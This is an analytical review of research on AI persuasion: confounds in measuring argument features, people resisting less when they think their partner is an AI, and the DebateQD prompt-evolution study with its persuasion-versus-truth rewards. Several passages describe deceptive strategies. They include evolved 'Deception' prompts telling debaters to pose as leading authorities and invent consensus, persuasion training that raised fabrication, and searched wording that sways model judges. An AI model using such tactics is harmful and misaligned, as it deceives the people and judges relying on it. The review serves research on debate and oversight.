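But adjustment is only as good as the measurements it uses. If the tool that counts claims mislabelled a random fifth of the arguments, then among those labelled as having many claims, long arguments would win 59% of the time and short ones 50%. Length would seem to matter again, only because a program can count words more accurately than claims.

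Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular feature. Suppose a prompt asking for evidence raises the win rate by ten points and adds five claims to the average argument. If each extra claim is associated with a 1.2-point higher win rate among arguments written from the same prompt, the analysis would attribute six of the ten points (5 × 1.2) to the claims. If the prompt had not changed the number of claims, the researcher could rule them out as the reason for its success. But the 1.2 figure is a correlation, so if arguments with more claims are also longer, the same method could attribute many of the same points to length.

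Randomly assigning a strategy prompt to each conversation gives stronger evidence about the prompt's effect, because each prompt is then used with similar questions and receivers on average. A reliable difference in success must therefore come from the prompt. But a prompt that asks for evidence may produce more claims, more words and a drier tone all at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of these features caused the difference.

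To separate the effects of features such as length and number of claims, researchers have to edit one feature and keep the others fixed. They could write one version with three claims in 60 words, another with three claims in 120 words and a third with six claims in 120 words. Comparing the first and second versions would test the effect of length, and comparing the second and third would test the effect of the number of claims. If researchers randomly assign the versions to people or judges, and each edit leaves the other features unchanged, those features can't explain a difference in the results.

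That condition is hard to meet. Stretching three claims to 120 words requires filler, which may annoy readers, so the experiment partly measures the effect of filler. Using a model as the editor can also introduce unintended changes, as in the Persuaficial paraphrases, where the vocabulary changed considerably even when a model was asked to preserve the text. A sensible precaution is to have the model rewrite the control version too, then measure every feature in both versions before showing them to anyone.

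### Effects from outside the text

Sometimes persuasion succeeds because of who people think they are talking to, rather than because of the argument. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung, published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening, with a partner who argued against their view. Some believed the partner was a person and others believed it was an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

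The evidence for weaker resistance comes from the receivers' part of the transcript. People who believed their partner was an AI expressed less open disagreement, used fewer negations and contrast words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino proposes that people see little point in arguing with something they think won't change its position. When they don't argue, they also miss the chance to strengthen their own view by thinking of reasons for it.

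Three further tests support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded or gave them the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when participants read a message they couldn't answer. These tests changed the proposed cause directly, so they are stronger evidence than the word counts.

The experiments also show how transcripts can mislead researchers. In both groups, the model was told to change the participant's mind, but its later replies depended on what the participant had written. If people objected less when they thought they were talking to an AI, the model had fewer objections to answer. A researcher who didn't know what participants had been told might notice fewer rebuttals in the successful conversations and wrongly conclude that rebuttals are unpersuasive.

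Some studies find little effect from who people think wrote the message. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers research in which conversations with an AI reduced such beliefs whether or not people recognised it as AI. In Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, researchers report little evidence that the AI's identity as the source drove its persuasiveness. The effect may depend on the subject. People can invent reasons for either side of a question of taste, such as when to exercise, while a conspiracy theory depends more on facts that the persuader can dispute.

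People's guesses about whether their partner is an AI are weaker evidence than what researchers tell them by random assignment. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* describes debates with GPT-4 in which people who believed they faced an AI were more likely to shift their opinions. That fits Tomaino's account, but those people were guessing, and some may have decided that their opponent was an AI because its arguments were so good.

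## How automated search produces persuasive strategies

Finding a good strategy prompt by hand takes a lot of trial and error, which a program can automate. The program tests candidate prompts in debates, discards the weak ones and asks a language model to write variations on the rest. Researchers call this prompt evolution. It changes the model's instructions but not its weights. Persuasion training does change the weights, and in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) it made two small models fabricate more than four times as often.

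A search that keeps only the highest-scoring prompts can end up with many versions of one idea. Models also tend to repeat themselves. In *Argument Collapse* (2026), models that received only a debate question kept producing the same main argument. Quality-diversity search deals with this by dividing the candidates into categories and improving each category separately, so it keeps a category even if its early candidates score poorly. DebateQD applies this method to debate strategies.

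### One generation of DebateQD

Reedi and colleagues start with 35 short prompts, five in each of seven categories: Rationality, Social Proof, Authority, Liking, Emotional Appeal, Deception and Inept Persuasion. Rationality includes "You use sharp analogies to win the debate", Authority includes "You're god", and Deception includes "You invent data".

The prompts compete in debates about QuALITY stories that the judge hasn't read. Reedi and colleagues use only hard questions, which people could answer with unlimited time but struggled with when rushed. They take at most one question per story and start with the shortest stories. The wrong answer in each debate is the option listed after the right one in the dataset, whereas Khan and colleagues used the most tempting wrong answer. Some wrong answers in DebateQD may therefore be easy to refute. Each turn is limited to 150 words and the whole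 transcript to 600, so each side speaks twice.

DebateQD compares its 35 strategies in a Swiss-style tournament, in which each strategy meets the closest-ranked opponent it hasn't already faced. Six rounds are enough, which makes about 100 matches instead of the 595 needed for every pair to meet. Each match has four debates, so that each strategy argues for both answers in both speaking positions, and the judge model's log-probabilities decide the winner. The program then calculates Elo ratings from all the matches.

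The program next removes the lower-rated half of each category, so a Rationality prompt can survive with a lower rating than a discarded Deception prompt. A rewriter, which is another copy of the same model, then writes replacements. It receives the category's name and description along with the surviving prompts, and has to write a new prompt in the same category that is "as persuasive as possible, interesting and general", in at most 200 words.

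The rewriter receives the prompts that survived, but not the debates or any information about which arguments won or why. Its changes are therefore guesses, which the next tournament tests by having the new prompts and the survivors compete. After 20 generations, the search has tried 385 prompts, including the original 35.

This procedure doesn't check that a new prompt belongs to its category. The rewriter is told to stay within the category, but a Deception prompt could drift towards claims of expertise and still count as Deception. The categories are therefore a more reliable record of a prompt's origin than of its instructions.

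### The Inept category

In the Inept category, the program removes the best prompts and keeps the worst. The starting prompts include "You use incoherent arguments" and "You use aggressive behavior". Reedi and colleagues use this category as a control. If the ratings measure how well a strategy argues, selecting for low ratings should make the strategies in this category worse.

The arguing did get worse. The average Elo rating of the Inept prompts stayed below 300 in the example run, and Reedi's bachelor's thesis on the same experiments, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, puts the lowest point below 200. The judge can evidently recognise very bad arguing, and the search can push ratings down as well as up.

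However, this control can't show how much of the improvement in the other categories came from selection. The rewriter might have produced better prompts even if the program had removed half of each category at random. A version with random removal would test this directly. The instructions for the Inept category are also contradictory, because the rewriter has to make the prompt more persuasive while using a strategy described as counterproductive.

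### Improvement over unguided generation

Reedi and colleagues tested whether evolution helps by comparing DebateQD with a simpler method called StaticGen. In StaticGen, a model gets three example prompts from each category and writes as many strategies as DebateQD tries in a full run. It receives no feedback on which ones did well, and its own prompts don't serve as examples for later ones. Both methods use the same models and the same number of debates.

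DebateQD had a higher average rating than StaticGen in every category except Inept, where the aim was a low rating. Without Inept, DebateQD averaged 544 and StaticGen 412. If both were rated in the same tournament, that gap predicts a 68% win rate for DebateQD. If they were rated in separate tournaments, easy wins against the Inept prompts could have inflated DebateQD's average. The comparison also can't separate the effect of selection from that of repeated rewriting, because StaticGen uses neither.

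The evolved prompts were also more varied. Reedi and colleagues embedded each prompt and measured the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between pairs, which was 0.366 for DebateQD and 0.296 for StaticGen. This average includes pairs within and across categories, so it could be high even if the prompts within each category all followed a single formula. In the published example of Deception, most of the later prompts are close variations on the same opening.

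In the example run, which used the smallest model and 100 questions, the average rating in each category rose by about 100 to 150 points in the first five generations and then more slowly. Reedi describes a plateau from generation 16 onwards. Rationality led for most of the run and passed 750 points by generation 16, but Deception overtook it in the last two generations.

This is weak evidence that lying eventually beats reasoning, because the change came at the end of one run, after progress had slowed, and small differences in rating can be noise. In the published example of Deception's evolution, the five prompts in generation 20 have similar openings, but their ratings range from 614 to 663. That gap predicts a 57% win rate for the higher-rated prompt. Averaging over a category reduces this noise, but repeated runs would show whether Deception regularly finishes first.

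The category's name also gives little information about what its successful prompts do. "You invent data" had the lowest initial rating (332) of the five Deception prompts in that example and was gone by generation 5. The more general "You try to manipulate" survived for at least 15 generations.

### Rewarding persuasion or truth

Reedi and colleagues designed DebateQD mainly to test whether rewarding persuasion or rewarding truth during the search produces strategies that work better on new questions. In the persuasion version, a strategy does well when the judge picks its answer, right or wrong. In the truth version, two strategies form a team but still defend opposite answers. The team succeeds only if the judge picks the right answer, so the debater defending the wrong one helps the team by losing.

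The truth version gives every question a difficulty rating, which replaces the rating of the team's opponent in the Elo formula. The formula then predicts the chance that the judge answers correctly.

The two versions differ in their instructions to the rewriter as well as in their rating systems, although the researchers say only the rating system differs. Any difference in results may therefore not be due to the reward alone. The truth version tells the rewriter to write two prompts at once and make them more truth-seeking, with no word limit, while the persuasion version asks for one prompt and sets a 200-word limit. The persuasion template also asks the rewriter to explain why its prompts achieve "the most truthful answer possible", which seems to be left over from the truth version. Working in teams could also affect the results, since a good strategy may get a poor rating because of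 its partner.

For each version, the researchers took the 15 highest-rated entries and measured the generalization gap, which is accuracy on the training questions minus accuracy on new ones. A large positive gap suggests overfitting, meaning that the search found strategies suited to the training questions in particular. The researchers used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and between 3 and 100 questions in each set. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

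| Model and reward | 3 questions | 5 questions | 10 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, persuasion | −2.27 | −2.77 | −1.08 | −0.37 |
| 7B, truth | 11.67 | 4.67 | 4.75 | 0.22 |
| 32B, persuasion | 1.52 | −1.92 | 0.04 | −0.29 |
| 32B, truth | 3.33 | 0.00 | 2.45 | −1.90 |
| 72B, persuasion | −7.11 | −2.27 | −0.71 | −0.41 |
| 72B, truth | 2.59 | −6.00 | 2.33 | 2.77 |

Persuasion had a lower gap than truth in 10 of the 12 conditions, and Reedi reports that eight of those 10 differences were statistically significant. Truth had the lower gap with the 32B model and 100 questions, and with the 72B model and five questions. Persuasion's largest advantage, 13.94 points, was with the smallest model and three questions. With 100 questions, its advantage was 0.59 points for the 7B model and 3.18 points for the 72B model.

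This count treats a negative gap as better than zero, although a negative gap only means that the strategies did better on the test questions than on the training questions, perhaps because the test questions were easier. With the 72B model and three questions, persuasion's gap of −7.11 is further from zero than truth's 2.59, yet it counts as a clear win for persuasion. If the gap closer to zero wins instead, persuasion wins 9 of the 12 conditions rather than 10, and loses a different set.

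The small question sets are a more serious problem. With three questions, each one is worth 33 percentage points, so a gap of 11.67 points is about a third of a question. The confidence intervals show how much the results might change with different strategies, but not with different stories, because the researchers resampled the 15 top entries and kept the questions fixed.

Persuasion might also produce a smaller gap between accuracy on training questions and accuracy on new ones without teaching the model to reason better. Suppose 100 strategies all have a true accuracy of 70%. On ten training questions, some will get nine or ten right by luck. If a researcher selects those strategies, their accuracy on new questions will fall to about 70%, a gap of about 20 to 30 points. Strategies chosen at random would have an average gap of about zero, even though they are equally accurate.

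The truth version selects for accuracy on the training questions, so it is more exposed to this kind of luck than the persuasion version, which never uses the correct answers. Accuracy on new questions is therefore a better test of which reward works. Reedi and colleagues report that the persuasion version often matched or exceeded the truth version on new questions, despite lower training accuracy. This result is more modest than the difference in gaps, but it would still be useful where the correct answers are unavailable.

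### Elo ratings and judge accuracy

Reedi and colleagues offer some evidence that a search that rewards winning does not produce strategies that mislead the judge. In a run with the 7B model and ten questions, strategies with higher Elo ratings also led to more accurate verdicts on new questions, with a correlation of 0.892. They measured accuracy by having two copies of the same strategy debate each other and checking whether the judge picked the right answer.

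The correlation includes all seven categories, and the Inept prompts could account for much of it. Two incoherent debaters give the judge little useful information, so those debates should have low accuracy as well as low ratings. A cluster of points that are low on both measures can produce a strong correlation even if the two measures are unrelated across the other strategies.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 30 ordinary strategies have an average rating of 550 and an average accuracy of 65%, while five inept ones average 200 and 45%. Within each group, ratings have a standard deviation of 50 points and accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, with no relationship between them. The correlation across all 35 strategies would still be about 0.85:

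r = (0.122 × 350 × 20) ÷ √[(0.122 × 350² + 50²) × (0.122 × 20² + 3²)] ≈ 0.85

The figure 0.122 is the share of ordinary strategies multiplied by the share of inept ones (30/35 × 5/35), and 350 and 20 are the differences between the groups' averages. In this example, ratings among the ordinary strategies do not predict which ones lead to more accurate verdicts.

The true figures may be different, and the ordinary strategies may well show a relationship. Recalculating the correlation without the Inept category would be a simple check, and recalculating it within each category would be a better one, but Reedi and colleagues give only the pooled figure. They describe the result as relatively weak evidence that debate leads to the truth, and warn against using persuasion as the only reward because it can encourage deception.

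### One model family and uneven starting prompts

DebateQD uses Qwen2.5 as debater, rewriter and judge. Using one model family keeps differences between models from complicating the comparison, but the evolved strategies may depend on Qwen2.5's biases. If the judge is biased towards confident claims of expertise, for instance, the search will favour prompts that exploit that bias. The rewriter may share it and write more such prompts. Testing the finished strategies on judges from other families would show how much of their success carries over. Reedi also notes that bias in the judge could undermine the search.

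The starting prompts make the categories hard to compare. "You use statistics to win debates" tells the model what to do, while "You are a serial killer", from Emotional Appeal, gives it a persona that is hard to connect with a question about a science-fiction story. Some Social Proof prompts, such as "There is a rise of feminism" and "Lots of people believe in supernatural", aren't instructions. Rationality's early lead may therefore come from better starting prompts rather than a more persuasive technique.

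Evolution may not remove this advantage. The search bases each category's new prompts on that category's survivors, so a poor start can affect many generations. But the rewriter could recover quickly, since it receives the category's name and description and can ignore the odd personas. A fairer comparison would start every category with five clear instructions of similar length and repeat the search several times with different wording.

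### Other ways to search

Before DebateQD, Khan and colleagues (2024) selected for persuasion with best-of-N selection, choosing the most convincing of up to 16 versions of each argument. Because this method selects individual arguments, researchers have to repeat it in every debate, and it doesn't produce a reusable strategy prompt. Asking a model to criticise and improve its arguments worked less well, and the choice of debater model mattered more than either technique. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, including judges whose preferences had played no part in the selection. DebateQD lacks a test with such judges. But Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates with verified quotations, which DebateQD's prompts don't provide.

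Evolution can also improve prompts for ordinary tasks, using debates to score them. In *Tournament of Prompts*, Nair, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) ran two prompts on the same task and had a model debate which response was better. The verdict changed the prompts' Elo ratings. A model then read the debate and combined the strengths of both prompts into a new one, so, unlike DebateQD's rewriter, it had some information about why one side won. The method reserved part of each generation for new prompts, which might otherwise be dropped before their ratings became reliable. On a customer-service test, the final prompts reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for the best rival method and 74.1% when a single verdict replaced the debate. The correlation between Elo ratings and accuracy was only 0.137 to 0.156. This isn't directly comparable with DebateQD's 0.892, because Nair and colleagues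 compared ratings with whether individual predictions were right, which varies randomly much more than a strategy's average accuracy.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes more use of the information in failed attempts. It shows a model the full record of an attempt along with written feedback, such as an error message, and asks the model to work out what went wrong and revise the prompt. It preserves variety without fixed categories by keeping prompts that achieve the best score on at least one training example. On four tasks, this way of choosing prompts raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always built on the current best prompt. Across six tasks, GEPA improved the small model Qwen3 8B by 9.6 points using about 3,900 attempts per task. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, gained 3.7 points using 24,000 attempts per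 task.

Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points without any changes, so evolved instructions don't have to be specific to the model that produced them. But these tasks involved mathematics, finding information and following instructions, and a strategy for persuading one judge may not transfer as well. Agrawal and colleagues also found that better methods tended to produce shorter prompts, whereas DebateQD's prompts grew much longer. Part of that difference arises because they compared GEPA with a method that fills its prompts with worked examples. GEPA's own prompts can still be far longer than the one-line instructions they start from.

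In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues reversed the reward and searched for instructions that would make a model fail. The prompt they found mixed irrelevant trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, into a normal request. It cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a mathematics test from 76% to 10%. Automated search can evidently find wording that strongly affects a model without resembling any familiar technique. A search for persuasive prompts could find wording that sways a model judge in the same way, so it is worth reading the winning arguments as well as their scores.

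Some methods adapt the strategy to the audience rather than seeking one prompt that works in general. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Compounding Failures in Agentic Persuasion via Taxonomic Strategy Retrieval* (2026) retrieves strategies and inserts them into the persuader's prompt as a plan. The persuader then has to address the opponent's stated reasons and focus on one premise at a time. *ARGUS* (2026) plans its arguments around a model of what the audience thinks. The researchers scored the arguments with Elo ratings and had a model play a sceptic and rate from 1 to 10 how far each argument had changed its position. Their judge, GPT-5.4, was stronger than the models writing the arguments, but a simulated sceptic can't show that a person would change their mind.

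Researchers can apply the same search methods to the judge. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) used GEPA and four other methods to revise the instructions of model judges that score chatbot conversations. A judge that agrees well with human ratings at first can agree less as the conversations change, and repeated revision restored some of that agreement. No method or schedule worked best in every setting. Revising a judge's prompt could also change which persuasive strategies win, so researchers would have to rerun the tournament before relying on the old ratings.

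## What evolved strategies look like as text

DebateQD's strategy prompts get much longer as they evolve. Reedi and colleagues measured the average word count and Flesch–Kincaid grade of the prompts in each category during a run with Qwen2.5-72B and three questions. Rationality prompts went from about 10 words to more than 200 in 20 generations. Reading grades rose too, fastest in the first four generations. Emotional Appeal prompts changed least. They start as personas, which may leave less to elaborate, but Authority prompts also start as personas, so that can't be the whole reason.

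By the end, the average Rationality prompt was longer than the 150 words the debater had to carry it out. It also exceeded the 200-word limit in the rewriter's instructions, so the rewriter doesn't reliably follow such limits.

The early jump in reading grade may mean very little. "You lie" has a grade of −3.0, because the formula doesn't suit two-word texts, and "You use data to help your argument" has a grade of 4.0. The first sentence of the highest-rated Deception prompt in generation 20, which tells the debater to start by "positioning yourself as the leading expert in the field", has a grade of 9.8. Once every prompt consists of sentences like this, adding more raises the word count but hardly changes the grade.

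Average length can also jump without any prompt growing gradually. If a category has five six-word prompts and the rewriter replaces two of them with 120-word prompts, the average goes from 6 words to about 52 in one generation.

### The embedding map

Reedi and colleagues also plot the prompts' embeddings using t-SNE, a method that reduces long lists of numbers to two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. Colour shows the category, darker points come from later generations, and larger points have higher Elo ratings.

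A map like this can show groups of similar prompts, or late prompts from two categories side by side. But t-SNE doesn't preserve larger distances, so a wide gap between two clusters doesn't mean the strategies are very different. The map also can't show which wording works best. Ratings tend to rise over the generations, so late prompts will usually be dark and large wherever they appear.

Researchers could use the original embeddings to better test whether, say, Deception has turned into Authority. They could check whether late Deception prompts are closer to late Authority prompts than to the original Deception prompts. But two long, polished prompts may resemble each other more than either resembles a short one like "You lie", even if they advise different things.

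*Beyond the Answer* (2026) reports that prompts evolved with GEPA, the method that learns from records of failed attempts, drifted in a consistent direction in embedding space. The paper suggests that some regions of that space contain better prompts. The same drift could also occur if the model rewriting the prompts tends to make similar edits each time.

### How Deception evolved

Reedi and colleagues print the evolution of only one category, deception, showing five prompts from every fifth generation. The starting prompts are blunt: "You lie", "You invent data", "You try to manipulate", "You falsely claim that everyone supports something" and "You overemphasize things like your qualifications". By generation 5, three of the five prompts instruct the debater to emphasise its "unparalleled expertise". In generation 20, all five instruct it to present itself as a leading authority, and at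 least three also instruct it to stress a broad consensus.

The category called Deception has therefore converged on the techniques of Authority and Social Proof. Both were already in the starting prompts, since exaggerating qualifications is a claim to authority and inventing universal support is false social proof. The search seems to have merged two of these prompts rather than produced a new technique. Which prompts it merged may have depended partly on chance, because in the first tournament the prompt about universal support was rated only 18 points above "You lie", a gap that predicts a 53% win rate. If a few verdicts had been different, the category might have filled with advice on lying.

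The later prompts no longer mention lying, at least in their published openings, but a debater that followed them would often have to. The debater is a language model arguing about a science-fiction story, so it has no "specific achievements and experiences" to share and no expert consensus to cite on why a ship's captain turned back. The debater may have ignored this advice, especially as the debate template tells it not to state its role.

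### The four-word prompt that kept up

In generation 10, "You try to manipulate" still had its original wording and the highest rating of the five Deception prompts. The table compares that rating with the average rating of the rewritten prompts in the same generation.

| Generation | "You try to manipulate" | Rewritten prompts (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 485 | None yet |
| 5 | 586 | 585 |
| 10 | 622 | 611 |
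| 15 | 628 | 633 |
| 20 | No longer present | 640 |

After 15 generations, the rewritten prompts led by only five points, which predicts a 51% win rate. The short prompt is unlikely to have lasted that long by luck. If the program had removed half of the prompts at random each round, any given prompt would have had about a 1 in 33,000 chance of surviving all 15.

A strategy prompt therefore doesn't need to be long to get a high rating, at least in this category. A vague instruction may help by leaving a capable model free to choose its own tactics. Still, the short prompt had disappeared by generation 20, so longer prompts may have had a small advantage in the end.

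In the first ten generations, the unchanged prompt's rating rose by 136 points, while the average for its category, Deception, rose by 165. Much of the category's apparent improvement could therefore reflect weaker competition rather than better prompts.

Prompt length and success both rise over the generations, so pooling every prompt from a run could produce a strong correlation between them even if length had no effect. Comparing prompts within one generation avoids this problem. In generation 10, the shortest Deception prompt had the highest rating.

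### Why the prompts get longer

Reedi and colleagues suggest three explanations, which could all be true at once. Longer prompts may contain more specific and useful instructions. They may also lead to longer arguments, which model judges may prefer. Finally, models may drift towards a typical length when they rewrite text repeatedly.

**More specific instructions.** Other prompt searches give this explanation some support. In *Beyond the Answer*, GEPA's prompts roughly doubled in length as they went from stating what to do to explaining how, with particular mathematical methods and warnings about common mistakes. But GEPA's rewriter can get those details from failed attempts, while DebateQD's rewriter has no such feedback and has to write advice that works "for debate about many topics". In the Deception example, "the leading authority" becomes "the undisputed authority" and "widespread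 support" becomes "overwhelming consensus", which adds emphasis but no new technique.

Prompts can also keep growing after the extra text has stopped helping. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) found that the largest gain on one question-answering test came early, while the prompts continued to grow. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) describes a search that includes steps to compress its prompts. Performance held steady or improved at several of these steps, but stagnated as the prompts grew in runs without compression. *ESPO* (2026) calls the problem "prompt bloat" and introduces a method whose prompts were 47% shorter than GEPA's and 3.8 percentage points more accurate across seven tests. The two methods differ in other ways too, so brevity may not explain the higher accuracy.

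**Judges may prefer longer text.** This explanation works only if longer prompts produce longer arguments. DebateQD sets word limits partly to prevent a bias towards length. The limits reduce differences in length, but one debater can still write 80 words and the other 150. Debaters may also exceed the limits, since the published settings allow up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per turn and the 150-word limit seems to depend on the model obeying its prompt.

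Models often miss length targets. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four models for summaries within 10% of a set length. Depending on the model, 7% to 60% of first drafts met the target. Staying under a maximum is easier, but Reedi and colleagues don't report how long the arguments in their debates were.

Evidence on whether model judges favor longer text is mixed. When Zarei and colleagues' four model judges preferred one of two summaries, it was the longer one 74% of the time, but only 57% of the time when the two were almost equally long. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of 21 judges, though it tested only one set of judging instructions. Neither study included Qwen2.5. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites research suggesting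 that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, a tight word limit might help a debater who can fit more information into the same number of words.

**Drift in repeated rewriting.** Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had models rewrite texts 50 times in a row, each time starting from the previous version. On average, texts became shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral. The researchers fitted a straight line to the starting and final values:

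final = I + s × initial

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings every text towards I ÷ (1 − s), called an attractor. For example, if I is 160 words and s is 0.2, one rewrite would take a 10-word text to 162 words and a 400-word text to 240, and further rewrites would bring both closer to 200.

DebateQD's starting prompts are so short that almost any attractor would make them longer. DebateQD also tells the rewriter to "take inspiration from" existing prompts. When Perez and colleagues used a similar instruction in the telephone game, texts moved towards attractors more strongly than when the instruction was to rephrase. However, attractors were weaker for length than for toxicity, and they didn't test Qwen2.5.

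The rewriter's instructions may affect prompt length more than any general tendency of evolution to make prompts longer. The rewriter has to make each prompt "more persuasive and interesting" but isn't asked to be brief, and it may treat the 200-word limit as a target. Evolution doesn't always lengthen prompts. In tests with Llama 3.3 70B in *CAPO* (2025), the evolutionary method EvoPromptGA produced prompts about 9% shorter than the starting ones, while another method, PromptWizard, produced prompts 23 times as long.

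If the rewriter writes only long prompts, no new short ones replace those the program removes. Average length would then rise even if the program removed prompts at random.

In the Inept category, the program keeps the prompts that lose, so if longer arguments helped prompts win, selection should favour short prompts there. Reedi and colleagues name only Emotional Appeal as growing less than the others, which suggests that the Inept prompts grew too. That would count against the judge's preference for longer arguments as the main cause of the growth. It wouldn't rule out useful detail, since specific instructions for arguing badly could make a debater lose more often.

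Rewriting alone could also explain why the Deception prompts became so similar. In *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026), models altered small computer programs 300 times in a row, with no selection. In 87% of these chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different program structures, whereas a conventional random method averaged about 143. The wording of the instruction made a large difference. In repeated runs, requests for "exploratory modifications" produced an average of 140 structures, compared with 1.7 for "a small mutation".

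### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most informative experiment would run DebateQD with random removal instead of selection. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) did something similar with arithmetic problems in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 different prompts and replaced bankrupt copies with new ones that used rewritten versions of successful prompts. When the market charged for output, the average answer length fell from 309 to 160 tokens over 25 rounds. When it rewarded accuracy, the average rose from 312 to 443 tokens.

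Answers also grew longer in a control condition with random removal, from 310 tokens to 383, so selection may not explain the whole increase in the accuracy market. With only ten runs, neither the control's increase nor the difference between 383 and the accuracy market's 443 was statistically significant. Pilgrim and colleagues measured the length of answers, not prompts, and their rewriter could add or remove sentences freely. A similar experiment on persuasion would need to test DebateQD's instructions alongside neutral ones.

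No published study appears to have run any of the experiments in this table on persuasive strategies. The last three columns give the result each explanation predicts.

| Proposed experiment | Extra instructions help | Judge prefers longer arguments | Rewriting causes the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove prompts at random | Slower growth | Slower growth | Similar growth |
| Start with 400-word prompts and no word limit | Prompts stay long | Prompts stay long | Prompts shrink towards the usual length |
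| Pad a short prompt without adding advice | No gain | Gain, if arguments get longer | No gain |
| Make all arguments equally long | Long prompts keep their lead | Their lead shrinks | Long prompts have no lead |

For the last experiment, researchers could use a procedure from Zarei and colleagues. A program counts the words in each text and prompts the model to revise it, up to 100 times, until the length is within 10% of the target. In their study, only 4 of 800 summaries still fell outside that range.

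Researchers could also delete instructions from a prompt. For example, they could remove the claim to expertise alone from a late Deception prompt, then the appeal to consensus alone, then both. Removing both matters because if either instruction is enough on its own, deleting just one would make no difference. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) found that pruning prompts, even into apparent gibberish, could match or beat leading automatic methods on several tasks. The same approach works on transcripts. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), removing everything after the opening statements left the verdict unchanged on 94% to 99% of questions, depending on the models.

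Changing the judge's model family would test whether the lead of long prompts depends on Qwen2.5's preferences. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Llama and two other models preferred answers with added padding, while Claude slightly preferred the originals. If long prompts kept their lead with a judge like Claude, a preference for padding would be unlikely to explain it.

### The debates remain largely unexamined

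Reedi and colleagues analyse the strategy prompts but not the arguments that the debaters wrote from them, and they recommend a closer study of both. As of December 2026, no later paper appears to have analysed these debates. Counting the words in each argument would show whether longer prompts produced longer arguments. Reading the Deception debates would show whether the models invented credentials or only argued about the story.

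*CRAwDAD* (2025) includes a small textual analysis of debates about cause and effect between Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 was more likely to accept its opponent's answer. Qwen3's arguments tended to be longer and to answer the opponent more directly, and its later replies were more negative in tone. But Qwen3 gave more correct answers before the debates began, so it may have been more persuasive because it was right more often. The observations about length and directness also come from selected debates in which neither model persuaded the other. DebateQD's transcripts would allow a fairer comparison, because both debaters are copies of the same model and each strategy defends both answers.

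## The number of factual claims

Models change more people's minds when they make more checkable factual claims in a conversation. This is the best-supported finding about human audiences, and most of the evidence comes from two studies by the same research group. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 19 models and eight strategy prompts on 707 British political issues. Their 2026 study compared newer models with expert human persuaders, then limited some of the models to human speed and length. In both studies, persuasion clearly rose with the number of claims, but it is harder to tell whether the claims caused the persuasion.

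### Eight strategy prompts

The 2025 study consists of three experiments. In total, 42,357 people took part, some of whom are counted more than once in the total of 76,977 participants. Their conversations with the models averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

In most of these conversations, the researchers assigned one of eight strategy prompts at random. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The information prompt told it to use facts and evidence, especially facts the receiver was unlikely to know. The debate prompt called for many arguments of the kinds British politicians use in Parliament, and the norms prompt called for signs that other people agreed. Three other prompts told the model to tell personal stories (storytelling), appeal to the receiver's own values (moral reframing), or draw out the receiver's views before arguing (deep canvassing). A mixed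 prompt described all of these strategies and let the model choose among them.

| Strategy prompt | Effect compared with basic prompt, all experiments (points) | Effect compared with basic prompt, third experiment (points) | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
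| Basic | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

The information prompt moved opinions by 10.60 points on average, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. It was the most persuasive prompt in three of the four sets of conversations. In the other set, which covered only ten issues and included many small models, the debate prompt did slightly better.

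The researchers assigned the prompts at random, so the differences in the table are effects of the prompts and didn't arise because interested receivers asked for more facts. The facts didn't necessarily cause these differences, though, because the information prompt also includes instructions to use analogies, correct misconceptions, cite studies and experts, and build a logical case instead of appealing to emotion. Any of these could have helped. Deep canvassing may have done badly partly because it delays the argument and receivers could leave after two turns.

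The models seem to have followed their instructions. GPT-4o graded 1,000 of the conversations for each strategy, and the strategy in the prompt always received the highest average score. No human checked these scores.

### Claims and changes of opinion

Despite its name, claim density is the total number of checkable claims in a whole conversation, so a persuader can raise it just by writing more. GPT-4o measured it by extracting 466,769 claims from 668,823 messages. Its instructions excluded anything obvious or widely known, so "buses need drivers" wouldn't count but "bus fares rose by 12% last year" would. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages, and their average counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

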